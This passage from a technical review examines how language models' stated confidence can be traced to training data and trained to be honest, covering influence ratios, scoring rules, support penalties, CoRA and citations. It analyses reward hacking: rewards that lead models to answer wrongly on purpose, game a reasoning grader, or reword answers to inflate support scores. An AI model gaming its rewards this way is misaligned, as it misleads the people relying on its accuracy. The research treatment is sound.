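Suppose a question has three content examples, which score 0.30, 0.12 and 0.04, and three confidence examples, which score 0.15, 0.10 and 0.02. The first content example scores higher than all three confidence examples, the second higher than two and the third higher than one. The content example therefore scores higher in six of the nine pairs and lower in three, so the ratio is 2. Only the order of the scores affects the ratio, so it would still be 2 if the highest score were 0.90 instead of 0.30.

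Ten examples of each kind give 100 pairs per question. Xia and colleagues add up the wins and losses across all questions before taking the ratio. They describe a model with a ratio above 1 as grounding its confidence more in content.

### Results for the OLMo models

Xia and colleagues tested eleven open models, counting versions from different stages of post-training, on 4,817 questions from five question sets. The table gives the ratios for the three finished OLMo models.

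| Model | Pretraining examples | Post-training examples | Both | Both, leaving out the stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.17 |

Only the 13-billion-parameter model had a ratio below 1, and it did on all five question sets. Xia and colleagues suggest that the model may imitate the language of certainty.

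The differences look smaller as percentages. Content examples won about 44 percent of the pairs for OLMo2-13B, 59 percent for OLMo2-7B and 54 percent for OLMo-7B. One larger model isn't enough to show that size lowers the ratio.

Other ways of summarising the same scores gave different results. For both OLMo2-13B and OLMo-7B, the most influential example was a confidence example from pretraining more than half the time, even though OLMo-7B has a ratio above 1. For OLMo2-13B, content examples had the higher average score, even though its ratio is below 1. Xia and colleagues conclude that relying only on the top example can mislead, but the disagreement also makes the ratio less convincing.

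The ratio did not correlate significantly with accuracy across question sets, but this is weak evidence of no relationship because each model had only five accuracies, one per set. When Xia and colleagues separated right answers from wrong ones, OLMo2-13B had clearly higher ratios for the right answers, while the smaller OLMo models showed no such pattern. Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo2-13B may have relied more on content when it had seen similar examples in training, but the results from the other models don't support this as a general rule.

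### Whether the ratio measures confidence

The last column of the table raises doubt about what TracVC measures, because leaving out the stated number has little effect. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, but a measure of what influenced a number should change when the number is removed. The question, answer and prompt contain dozens of tokens and "0.95" only a few, so most of the gradient probably comes from the surrounding text. The ratio may therefore reflect which examples resemble a request for a probability, whether the model replies "0.95" or "0.2".

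A better target would be the model's preference for a high number over a low one. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Wired for Overconfidence*. They take the model's raw scores for the first tokens of six high numbers, from 70 to 99, and subtract the average for six low ones, from 0 to 30. In two 3-billion-parameter models, they replaced wrong answers with correct ones and asked for the confidence again. Changes in their measure correlated with changes in the stated number at 0.82 and 0.73. The measure has a gradient, so an influence function could trace it directly.

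TracVC also depends on shared words in two ways. It uses BM25 to select examples by word overlap, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge. It then takes gradients only for the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token as it enters the model. A text produces a gradient only for the tokens it contains, so two texts can have similar gradients only if they share tokens. Later layers affect how much each shared token counts, but a Spanish page from which the model learned the moon's diameter would still get little credit, even if the search found it.

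The confidence examples probably varied little from question to question, because the prompt was always the same and the stated number had few likely values. BM25 must therefore often have retrieved the same documents. A few unusual documents could have shifted a model's ratio on thousands of questions, so the evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of questions.

Xia and colleagues didn't check their influence scores by retraining. If confidence examples caused OLMo2-13B's assured tone, retraining without them should make the model less sure. However, deletions had only weak and inconsistent effects in Luo and colleagues' abstention experiment. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that individual influence scores are noisy and use the ratio only for whole sets of questions, so TracVC can't certify a single answer.

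Even an accurate ratio wouldn't separate deserved from undeserved confidence. A model has to learn somewhere what a probability of 0.9 means, and conversations in which an assistant gives low numbers for obscure questions could improve its calibration. A well-calibrated model could therefore still be strongly influenced by confidence examples. Content examples need only share words with the question and the model's answer, which may be wrong. Both 7-billion-parameter models had their highest ratios on TruthfulQA, whose questions are about misconceptions that training text often repeats. A more direct test would compare the ratio with overconfidence.

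### Which corpus OLMo 2 trained on

The papers also differ on which data the models were trained on. Xia and colleagues list Dolma 1.7 as the pretraining corpus for every OLMo model they tested, and they searched an existing index of it. But in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the technical report on OLMo 2, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) instead name olmo-mix-1124, with dolmino-mix-1124 for a later stage. Min and colleagues also used olmo-mix-1124 for their counts. *OLMoE* (2024) describes Dolma 1.7 as the corpus for earlier OLMo models.

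The two corpora only partly overlap. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), olmo-mix-1124 takes its academic papers, mathematics and encyclopedia text from Dolma 1.7, but its web pages come from DCLM and its code from StarCoder. Some of the pretraining examples in the OLMo 2 results may therefore be pages the model never trained on. The influence scores would not show this, because anyone can compute a gradient for any text, whether or not the model trained on it.

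The pretraining ratios (0.75 and 1.12) and the combined ratios (0.78 and 1.42) are therefore unreliable as evidence about OLMo 2's own training data. The post-training ratios come from separate datasets and don't have this problem. They differ even more between the two OLMo 2 models, at 0.80 and 1.72.

### Evidence from inside the models

Experiments on the internal states of other models suggest that models can learn something about when to be confident. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, the main model they studied, estimates its confidence at the end of an answer and retrieves that estimate when it states its confidence. When they copied the internal state at that point from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell. The stored estimate also held information about stated confidence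 that token probabilities could not explain. Gemma stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one about 71 percent of the time.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found a weaker connection in three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They looked for directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction tracked how often the model got a question right, with a correlation of 0.80. Another tracked stated confidence and was almost perpendicular to the first (cosine similarity below 0.04). When the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, a different method gave directions that were partly opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63.

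These results suggest that a model may also be overconfident because what it writes doesn't reflect information it has about when it is likely to be wrong. In that case, tracing the answer would reveal little support in the training data, and tracing the stated number would reveal habits of expression, but neither would show that the model already had a usable estimate of its own accuracy.

### Influence as a measure of uncertainty

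Researchers can also use influence scores to estimate how much an answer depends on which documents happened to be in the corpus. Statisticians have long measured this dependence with the jackknife, which leaves out one observation at a time, recalculates the result and measures how much it varies. *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) explains that the infinitesimal jackknife approximates the same results without retraining.

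Ghosal, Zhou and Hooker (2022), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife and Combinations of Models*, give the variance of a prediction as

variance = (1/*n*²) × Σ *U*ᵢ²

where *n* is the number of observations and *U*ᵢ is the rate at which the prediction changes as weight shifts towards observation *i*. They express weights as shares of the dataset, so each *U*ᵢ is *n* times an influence score for one whole document. The formula then simplifies to

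spread ≈ √(sum of the squared influence scores)

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each document appears twice or not at all in the training data of the model that answers by counting documents. With one document saying "Paris", the influence score is 0.111, so the estimated spread is also 0.111. The model's actual probability would be either 0.5 or 0.75, which gives a standard deviation of 0.125, so the estimate is fairly close. With a thousand such documents, each score is about 0.000001, and the estimated spread is √1,000 times that, or about 0.00003.

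| Documents | Probability of the leading answer | Estimated spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 saying "Paris" | 0.667 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 saying "Paris" | 0.999 | 0.00003 |
| 1,000 saying "Lyon" | 0.999 | 0.00003 |
| 500 saying each | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| None | 0.5 | 0 |

The first two rows show why this approach is attractive. As support grows, the answer becomes more stable and the spread falls, even though every document's score becomes tiny. But the spread measures how stable the answer is, not whether it is true, so a thousand documents that falsely say "Lyon" give exactly the same spread as a thousand that correctly say "Paris".

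The last row shows another problem, which is that the spread is zero when there are no documents to reweight. Something similar can happen when a language model is asked for the diameter of an obscure moon of Uranus. If its guess comes from thousands of pages about other moons, reweighting those pages may hardly change the answer, even though none of them gives the diameter of the moon in question.

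The estimate also assumes that each document is included or left out independently of the others. If the thousand "Paris" documents are copies of one page, a different corpus might have lacked them all. Doubling or dropping the whole group at random would give a probability of either nearly 1 or 0.5, a spread of 0.25. Even applied to the whole group, the formula would give a spread of only 0.001, the sum of the documents' scores.

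Ghosal and colleagues showed in simulations that predictions can be stable across datasets and still be wrong. They built 95 percent intervals around predictions and checked whether each one contained the average prediction over many datasets and whether it contained the true value. For random forests (averages of many decision trees) with shallow trees, the intervals reliably contained the average prediction on all three test functions. On two of the functions, they missed the true value much too often because the forests made the same mistake on every dataset.

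Ghosal and colleagues tested neural networks with a single hidden layer of 1 to 20 units and found that the variance estimates were valid only for very small networks with a smooth activation function. Some of the variation came from the random starting parameters, which the formula ignores. Language models have billions of parameters, so there is little reason to trust the formula's variance estimates for them.

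### Daunce

*DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty to estimate influence, rather than using influence scores to estimate uncertainty. The method trains several slightly different versions of a model, each on a random subset of the data with random changes to the training objective. It records every version's loss on each training example and on the answer. An example gets a high score if its loss and the answer's loss tend to rise and fall together across versions. The Bayesian influence functions described earlier use a similar covariance but change the parameters directly.

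Daunce did well in tests of fidelity. On small image classifiers, it predicted the effects of retraining better than TRAK and LoGra, and about as well as EK-FAC. Pan and colleagues also used it to rank 20,000 mathematical training examples for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Retraining without the top 500 to 3,000 examples lowered accuracy more than it did with LoGra's ranking. On an instruction-following Llama model, Daunce did slightly worse than LoGra when 5,000 examples were removed, but better when more were removed.

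Pan and colleagues also applied Daunce to OpenAI's GPT models, without access to their parameters or gradients. As far as they knew, this was the first use of data attribution on proprietary language models. However, Daunce needs access to the training examples it scores, so it can trace outputs to a customer's fine-tuning data but not to OpenAI's private pretraining corpus.

A developer could use the same collection of models to check confidence by measuring how much the probability of "3,475 kilometres" varies among them. Pan and colleagues don't use Daunce for this. In their experiments, they replace covariance with correlation. This improves attribution but removes the size of the variation, which a confidence check would need. Even with the size restored, the check would measure only how stable the probability is across the models. The models also start from the same trained model, so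 a mistake from pretraining could remain in all of them.

### Tracing an internal direction

A third approach is to trace something inside the model. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start with a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. They replace the gradient of the answer's loss in the influence formula with the gradient of the activation along that direction:

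influence = ∇(activation along the direction) · *H*⁻¹∇(loss on the training example)

As written, a positive score means that training on the example would lower the activation. The method ranks examples by their effect on the trait rather than on the exact words of one response.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on four datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction and on a sycophancy direction, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained. Concept Influence was better than ordinary influence functions at choosing which examples to remove, and it took about the same time (1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161). Comparing activations with the direction, without any gradients, took 57 seconds, but sometimes failed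 completely when the training data was very different from the test questions.

Applying this method to certainty would first require a direction that represents it. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) finds one for uncertainty that a model expresses in words, and Miao and Ungar find one for numerical confidence. They asked each question with eleven prompts to obtain high and low confidence, then averaged the difference in activations. Adding or subtracting this direction moved Mistral-7B's average confidence on trivia questions from 56 percent to as high as 94.5 or as low as 34.5 percent. But the direction was almost perpendicular to the one for accuracy, so tracing it would show where the model learned to express confidence, but not whether that confidence was justified.

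Certainty may also be a poor thing to trace. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short logic puzzles, some with too little information to settle the answer. Suppressing the 20 features most specific to uncertainty reduced correct expressions of doubt from 99 percent to zero, while suppressing the 20 most specific to certainty had no effect. They concluded that certainty is the model's default, which a few uncertainty features can override. If so, a model may sound too sure because training gave it too few examples of appropriate doubt, and ranking the training examples it did have can't identify the missing ones. It would make more sense to trace the uncertainty features and look for the kinds of question on which they fail to activate.

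Strengthening those features also had little effect on numerical confidence scores. It corrected 30 of 82 cases in which the model should have said "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 in which it gave a confidence score of 5 out of 5 without enough information. Tracing a model's verbal hedging to its training data may therefore reveal little about a numerical confidence such as "0.95".

A developer would then need a model with public training data and would have to extend the method beyond fine-tuning to pretraining. The developer would also need to test the scores by retraining the model without the examples that scored highest for certainty. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) found that networks could still learn a concept after researchers removed the most important examples for it. The retrained model might likewise be as confident as before.

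The most informative test would compare answers that depend on pages stating the fact with answers that have no support in the corpus. The developer would remove or rewrite the examples that most increased stated confidence, retrain the model, and ask the same questions. If confidence fell equally in both groups, this would show that the traced examples had made the model sound sure in general. If it fell mainly for the unsupported answers, while accuracy stayed the same, this would show that the examples were a cause of undeserved confidence.

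## Penalising confidence that exceeds support

A developer who could score the support for each answer might use the score in training, cutting the reward whenever the model states more confidence than its support justifies. The fifth premise assumes that this, or some gentler use of the score, would make stated confidence more honest. But if developers have questions with known answers, they can already train models to state honest confidence without tracing answers to training data, so a support penalty has to improve on that method.

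### Why right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing

The simplest reward in reinforcement learning is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Answering "I don't know" scores 0, while a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right scores 0.05 on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under this grading, and they found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks use it. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a lucky guess stated with 0.99 confidence scores the same as one stated with 0.1.

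### The Brier score

The Brier score fixes this by charging for the distance between confidence and outcome. Let *c* be the stated confidence and *a* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The loss is (*c* − *a*)², so a confidence of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

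Only the first term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when *c* equals *p*. A model that is right nine times in ten has an expected loss of 0.09 if it reports 0.9, 0.10 if it reports 1 and 0.25 if it reports 0.5. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest reporting minimises the expected loss. Many natural-looking penalties aren't proper. If the loss were the gap between *c* and *a*, for example, the same model would minimise its expected loss by reporting 1.

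Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with a reward for correctness in a method called RLCR:

reward = *a* − (*c* − *a*)²

An honest model has an expected score of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model maximises its expected score by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right.

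*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used another proper rule, the logarithmic score, which gives a reward of log *c* for a right answer and log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. The model wrote its answer and then gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training rewarded only the confidence.

The table uses expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A score of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every group. AUROC, as before, is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

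| Test questions | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used in training) | Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other question sets | Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| TriviaQA (used in training) | Before training | 63.1% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
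| | Rewarding Doubt | 63.1% | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| MedQA, medical exam questions | Before training | 50.7% | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| | Rewarding Doubt | 51.6% | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | Before training | 68.6% | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| | Rewarding Doubt | 71.6% | 0.29 | 0.64 |

Both methods nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with little or no loss of accuracy. They did less well on other kinds of question. A calibration error of 0.21 is still large, and Damani and colleagues found that their model could assign high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

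The TriviaQA result is more relevant to the recall of training data, because the model had to answer from memory. Damani and colleagues gave their model eight paragraphs with each HotpotQA question, having removed none, one or both of the relevant ones, so it may have learned largely to notice missing evidence in the prompt.

Both methods need an answer key, and the calibration they produce weakens on unfamiliar subjects. A support score doesn't need an answer key and might fill these gaps.

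### Rewards that models can exploit

RLCR needs its correctness term because the Brier score alone can favour deliberately wrong answers. A model that reports 90 percent confidence and has a 90 percent chance of being right would expect to lose 0.09, while a model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would lose nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Brier or logarithmic score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. Rewarding Doubt avoids this only because it fixes the answer before it trains the confidence.

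Getting the balance slightly wrong can also do damage. If the Brier term counts double, an honest model's expected reward is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below a half. The model would then do better to fail on purpose at any question it would probably get wrong. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, this reward cut accuracy on hard questions to 9.6 percent, compared with 21.0 percent for a right-or-wrong reward and 20.3 percent for RLCR's formula. Accuracy collapsed completely on one mathematics dataset but barely changed on another, so the incentive to fail on purpose doesn't always have that effect.

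Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one, with *f*′ and *g*′ their slopes. At every level of confidence, the reward must satisfy

*f*′(*c*)/(*c* − 1) = *g*′(*c*)/*c* ≤ 0

and a right answer given with almost no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong one. For RLCR, both fractions equal −2.

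A reward can meet the condition and still penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. One such reward is *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, where *c* is the reported confidence. If the true chance of being right is 0.5, overstating it by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.055, while understating it by 0.2 lowers it by 0.032. Reporting 0.5 still gives the highest expected reward, so a developer who worries mainly about overconfidence can use this reward without giving the model a reason to understate its confidence.

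### Adding a penalty for missing support

Now let *s* be a support score from 0 to 1, which a tracing tool assigns to the answer. The obvious penalty subtracts *λ* times the excess of confidence over support:

reward = *a* − (*c* − *a*)² − *λ* × max(*c* − *s*, 0)

While *c* is above *s*, any increase in *c* adds *λ* times that increase to the penalty. This lowers the best report from *p* to *p* − *λ*/2, or to *s* if that is higher. If *s* is above *p*, the best report is still *p*.

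If a model is right 90 percent of the time on some kind of question, with *s* = 0.3 and *λ* = 1, its best report is 0.4. Reporting 0.4 instead of 0.9 raises the expected Brier loss from 0.09 to (0.4 − 0.9)² + 0.09 = 0.34. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, again with *λ* = 1.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Support score | Best report | Brier loss if honest | Brier loss at best report |
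|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented fact, support found | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Documented fact, support missed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Correct sum that no page states | 0.99 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Guess about an obscure moon | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Popular claim, usually false | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The Brier score already makes honest reporting the best policy, so the penalty cannot improve on it. The penalty breaks Tan and colleagues' safety condition because, above *s*, the two fractions become −2 + *λ*/(1 − *c*) and −2 − *λ*/*c*, which are equal only if *λ* is zero. It lowers the score by the same amount for right and wrong answers, so it discourages confidence above *s* in both cases.

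A tracer that misses real support therefore trains the model to be underconfident, and misses are common. TrackStar put a passage entailing the fact in its top ten only about half the time. The damage depends on whether the model can predict the misses, since it states its confidence without access to *s*. If the tracer always fails on facts from Spanish pages, for example, the model will learn to report 0.4 for those facts. If the tracer misses half of all documented facts at random, the model's best strategy is to report 0.65 for all of them, with an expected Brier loss of 0.15.

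Popular falsehoods cause the opposite error. Suppose a model says with 0.95 confidence that the Great Wall of China is visible from the moon, and *s* is also 0.95 because many pages repeat the claim. The Brier loss is 0.90, but the support penalty is zero. The Brier term can correct the model only when there is an answer key, and support was meant to cover the cases without one. Penalising any gap between confidence and support, in either direction, would make matters worse. For claims that are right only one time in ten and have a support score of 0.95, the best report would rise from 0.1 to 0.6, and the Brier loss would again rise from 0.09 to 0.34.

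The penalty could still help a model that training has failed to make honest. If a model reports 0.9 for unsupported answers that are right 40 percent of the time, lowering its reports by 0.5 makes them match their accuracy. But *λ* sets the size of that reduction regardless of the evidence, so the same setting would also take 0.5 off an unsupported answer for which 0.9 was the right confidence.

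Using support to set the weight of the Brier term would be safer. Multiplying that term by a number that doesn't depend on *c* leaves honest reporting optimal, so a developer could give questions on thinly documented subjects a weight of 1 and others a weight of 0.5. The weight shouldn't exceed 1, because Tan and colleagues found that a heavier Brier term rewards deliberate failure. The weight should also depend on the question, not the answer, or the model could lower its risk by choosing better-documented answers.

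### CoRA, the nearest tested design

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, tested a penalty of the same form, with support from the model's own written reasoning in place of support from training data. The model reasons through a multiple-choice question and picks an option. A second model then grades the reasoning from 0 to 1, without seeing the correct answer, on whether it uses relevant evidence, hangs together and leads to the chosen option. That grade is *Q*. The confidence *C* is the probability that the model gives to its chosen option, so CoRA works on token probability and not on stated confidence. With *A* as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

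*R* = *A*(1 + 0.2*T*) − 0.2(1 − *A*)*C* − 0.1 × max(*C* − *Q*, 0)

where *T* is a bonus that grows with *Q* and shrinks as *C* and *Q* move apart.

Xiong and colleagues trained three models on 200 questions from each of three datasets and tested them on 500 more. Each cell in the table gives two percentages, the first for a right-or-wrong reward and the second for CoRA. The last column gives the average gap between *C* and *Q*, as graded by Llama 3.1 70B.

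| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Gap between *C* and *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA | Ministral 3 8B | 79.8 → 80.2 | 7.9 → 6.6 | 4.6 → 1.7 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2 → 76.4 | 13.9 → 11.1 | 10.3 → 9.5 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 61.8 → 63.4 | 29.9 → 25.6 | 15.7 → 11.3 |
| MedQA | Ministral 3 8B | 66.8 → 64.6 | 30.4 → 31.9 | 5.8 → 5.1 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.4 → 52.0 | 35.2 → 39.7 | 22.3 → 20.3 |
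| | Gemma 2 9B | 54.6 → 55.6 | 43.3 → 42.2 | 16.9 → 6.0 |
| OpenBookQA | Ministral 3 8B | 86.4 → 87.4 | 11.5 → 11.7 | 4.6 → 3.7 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 82.6 → 86.0 | 10.7 → 11.9 | 9.5 → 5.7 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 84.2 → 84.0 | 14.5 → 14.1 | 7.6 → 7.3 |

The gap between confidence and graded support narrowed in all nine cases, but calibration improved in only five. With 500 test questions, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The clearest gains were in mathematics, where a grader can check the working.

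Gemma's result on medical questions is the most worrying. The average grade for its reasoning rose from 82.6 to 94.5 percent, but it got only 55.6 percent of the questions right. Its average confidence was probably about 98 percent under either reward. The gap between confidence and grade narrowed because the grade rose, and the model was as overconfident as before. Two other graders gave the same reasoning 78.7 and 84.1 percent, so some of the improvement was specific to one grader.

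The reward helps to explain this. With the published weights, a model that could set *C* freely would do best by matching it to *Q* when its chance of being right was above about 56 percent, and setting it to zero otherwise. CoRA therefore rewards matching the grader's score rather than the probability of being right. Xiong and colleagues also warn that reasoning can look supportive without reflecting how the model reached its answer, which is the problem attribution was meant to solve.

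### What developers have rewarded so far

No published training run appears to use training data attribution to decide how to reward stated confidence. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) comes close in method, using attribution during reinforcement learning to filter out practice answers whose reasoning looks spurious. A reward based only on the final answer would miss this flaw. But the method scores practice answers for their value as training material and does not assess confidence.

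Attribution scores may also be untrustworthy in this setting. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning, then tried to trace it to the training steps that had taught it. Ranking the steps by gradient size alone, without reference to the behaviour, found the right steps more than four times as often as chance. In two of three training runs, this matched or beat the best attribution method. One signal, based on the words that trigger the behaviour, worked in all three runs.

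Two other experiments reward agreement with documents. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 to quote Wikipedia, which was probably in its training data. Their method, Quote-Tuning, samples several responses to each question and measures how many of the 25-character sequences in each response appear exactly in Wikipedia. It then trains the model to prefer responses with more overlap.

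In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 if a checking model found no contradiction between the response and a set of web pages, and 0 if it found any. On short factual questions, the share of wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 60.6 to 27.6 percent. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6).

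This is the best evidence that a reward based on documents can make a model more honest. Unlike the support penalty, it punishes contradiction but not missing support, so an answer isn't penalised when the search finds nothing. However, "I don't know" always earns a reward of 1, which is at least as much as any answer can expect. Only a second term, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour, stops it from declining every question. When Chen and colleagues made that term too weak, the model gave short, uninformative responses.

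### How a support reward could go wrong

The first obstacle is the amount of computation tracing requires. If a developer trained on 20,000 questions, as Damani and colleagues did, and sampled eight answers to each, one pass through the questions would produce 160,000 answers to trace. If a hundred machines read the full gradient index in ten hours, as estimated earlier, and handled a thousand answers per reading, tracing them all would take more than two months. By comparison, Bani-Harouni and colleagues' training runs each took seven days on a single GPU. The model would also change throughout training, so the stored gradients would go out of date.

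A model could also learn to raise its support score by changing its wording. Quote-Tuning raised Llama 2's overlap with Wikipedia from 34.9 to 54.5 percent on one set of questions. Picking the response with the most overlap out of 32 from the original model gave 50.4 percent, so most of the gain required no new knowledge. The share of responses that were both truthful and informative on TruthfulQA also rose, from 46.6 to 51.5 percent, probably largely because Wikipedia is reliable. A reward for matching the whole training corpus would equally encourage the model to copy the myths in that corpus.

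Even with perfect tracing, the penalty would favour common claims. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance to an answer that few pages state (*s* = 0.1) and 40 percent to a rival that many pages repeat (*s* = 0.9). Under RLCR the first answer earns 0.36 on average and the rival 0.16. With the support penalty at *λ* = 1, the first answer earns only 0.11, so the model earns more by giving the rival, which it rates as probably wrong. In longer responses it could avoid the choice by making only safe claims. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for the percentage of its claims that no page contradicted, it shifted towards statements that were true but less relevant.

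The penalty does the most harm to answers the model has soundly derived. The correct sum in the table loses half its confidence because it doesn't appear on any page, and a newly proved theorem would be penalised for the same reason. A developer could exempt arithmetic and proofs, or count checked working as support, as CoRA tries to do. But someone would then have to decide which answers the model had derived and which it had recalled, and many answers mix the two.

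### Milder uses of a support score

No direct evidence supports using training-data support as a training penalty, and simple arithmetic counts against it. Support looks more useful where it can't override honest reporting.

One option is to make support an input to a calibrator, a small separate model that predicts whether an answer is right. The calibrator learns from questions with known answers how much weight to give support, so a poor tracer does little harm. Zhang and colleagues used RedPajama word counts this way, alongside token probabilities, and concluded that the counts help most where the model's own confidence is unreliable.

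TrackStar's results suggest that information about support would reduce a calibrator's loss only slightly. A calibrator that used only the model's overall accuracy would assign every answer a confidence of 0.71, with an expected Brier loss of 0.206. If it also used whether the tracer had found an entailing passage, it would assign about 0.81 or 0.62, and the loss would fall to 0.197. The penalty would have made the loss larger.

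A low support score could also trigger a search or a refusal. QuCo-RAG uses missing co-occurrence to trigger searches, where a false alarm does little harm. Refusals do more harm, because the user loses an answer that may have been right. Tan and colleagues describe a scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues for deciding when to refuse. A right answer scores 1, a refusal scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9, so answering has a higher expected score than refusing only when the chance of being right is above 90 percent. A support score could inform the estimate of that chance through the calibrator, but shouldn't replace it.

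Agreement among a model's own sampled answers is an alternative to any such trigger, and measuring it requires no access to the corpus. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing. They rewarded the model for saying "sure" when at least five of the ten agreed with its answer and "unsure" otherwise, with a separate reward for correct answers. Before training, their Llama model answered 68.4 percent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, which they hadn't used for training. Afterwards, it gave correct, "sure" answers to 61.7 percent. When they trained on a single uncertainty score per question instead, that figure was only 47.3 percent, and refusals were slightly worse. Neither agreement among samples nor a count of supporting pages can catch a falsehood that the model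 repeats every time.

Slow and imperfect tracing is best suited to audits. Before a release, a developer could trace 400 randomly chosen confident answers and have people read the top-ranked pages for each. If 60 of the answers had no visible support and no sound derivation, the share among all the model's confident answers would probably be between 12 and 19 percent. Missed support would inflate that figure, so the auditors would also need to test the tracer on facts whose sources they knew. One pass through the index would be enough to trace the whole sample. As long as the developer kept the results out of the reward, training would not encourage the model to reword its answers to pass the audit.

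## Citing retrieved documents instead

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer and attach links to what they write. The links give a user something that an influence score can't, which is a page to open and read. This approach, called retrieval-augmented generation, usually works in four steps:

1. The system turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns pages or passages that match.
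3. The system puts their text into the model's prompt, next to the question.
4. The model writes an answer and marks which page supports which statement.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek logs donated by 613 users. When ChatGPT searched, it received about 43 links per prompt on average and cited about four.

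A citation is a kind of corroborative attribution, so it need not point to what caused the answer. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, lists three things a reader needs to know about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. Readers can normally check the first two by opening the page. The third is harder, because a correct citation verifies only that a source makes the claim, not that the claim is true. A travel blog, for example, can state that the Great Wall of China is visible from the moon.

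### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well a system cites. Citation recall is the share of statements about the world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Suppose a chatbot writes four sentences about the moon:

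| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages say |
|---|---|---|
| The moon is 3,475 kilometres across. | A | A gives this diameter |
| It circles Earth in 27.3 days and always shows us the same face. | B and C | B gives the period, and C explains the constant face |
| It has almost no atmosphere. | D | D describes only craters |
| Its gravity is about a sixth of Earth's. | None | |

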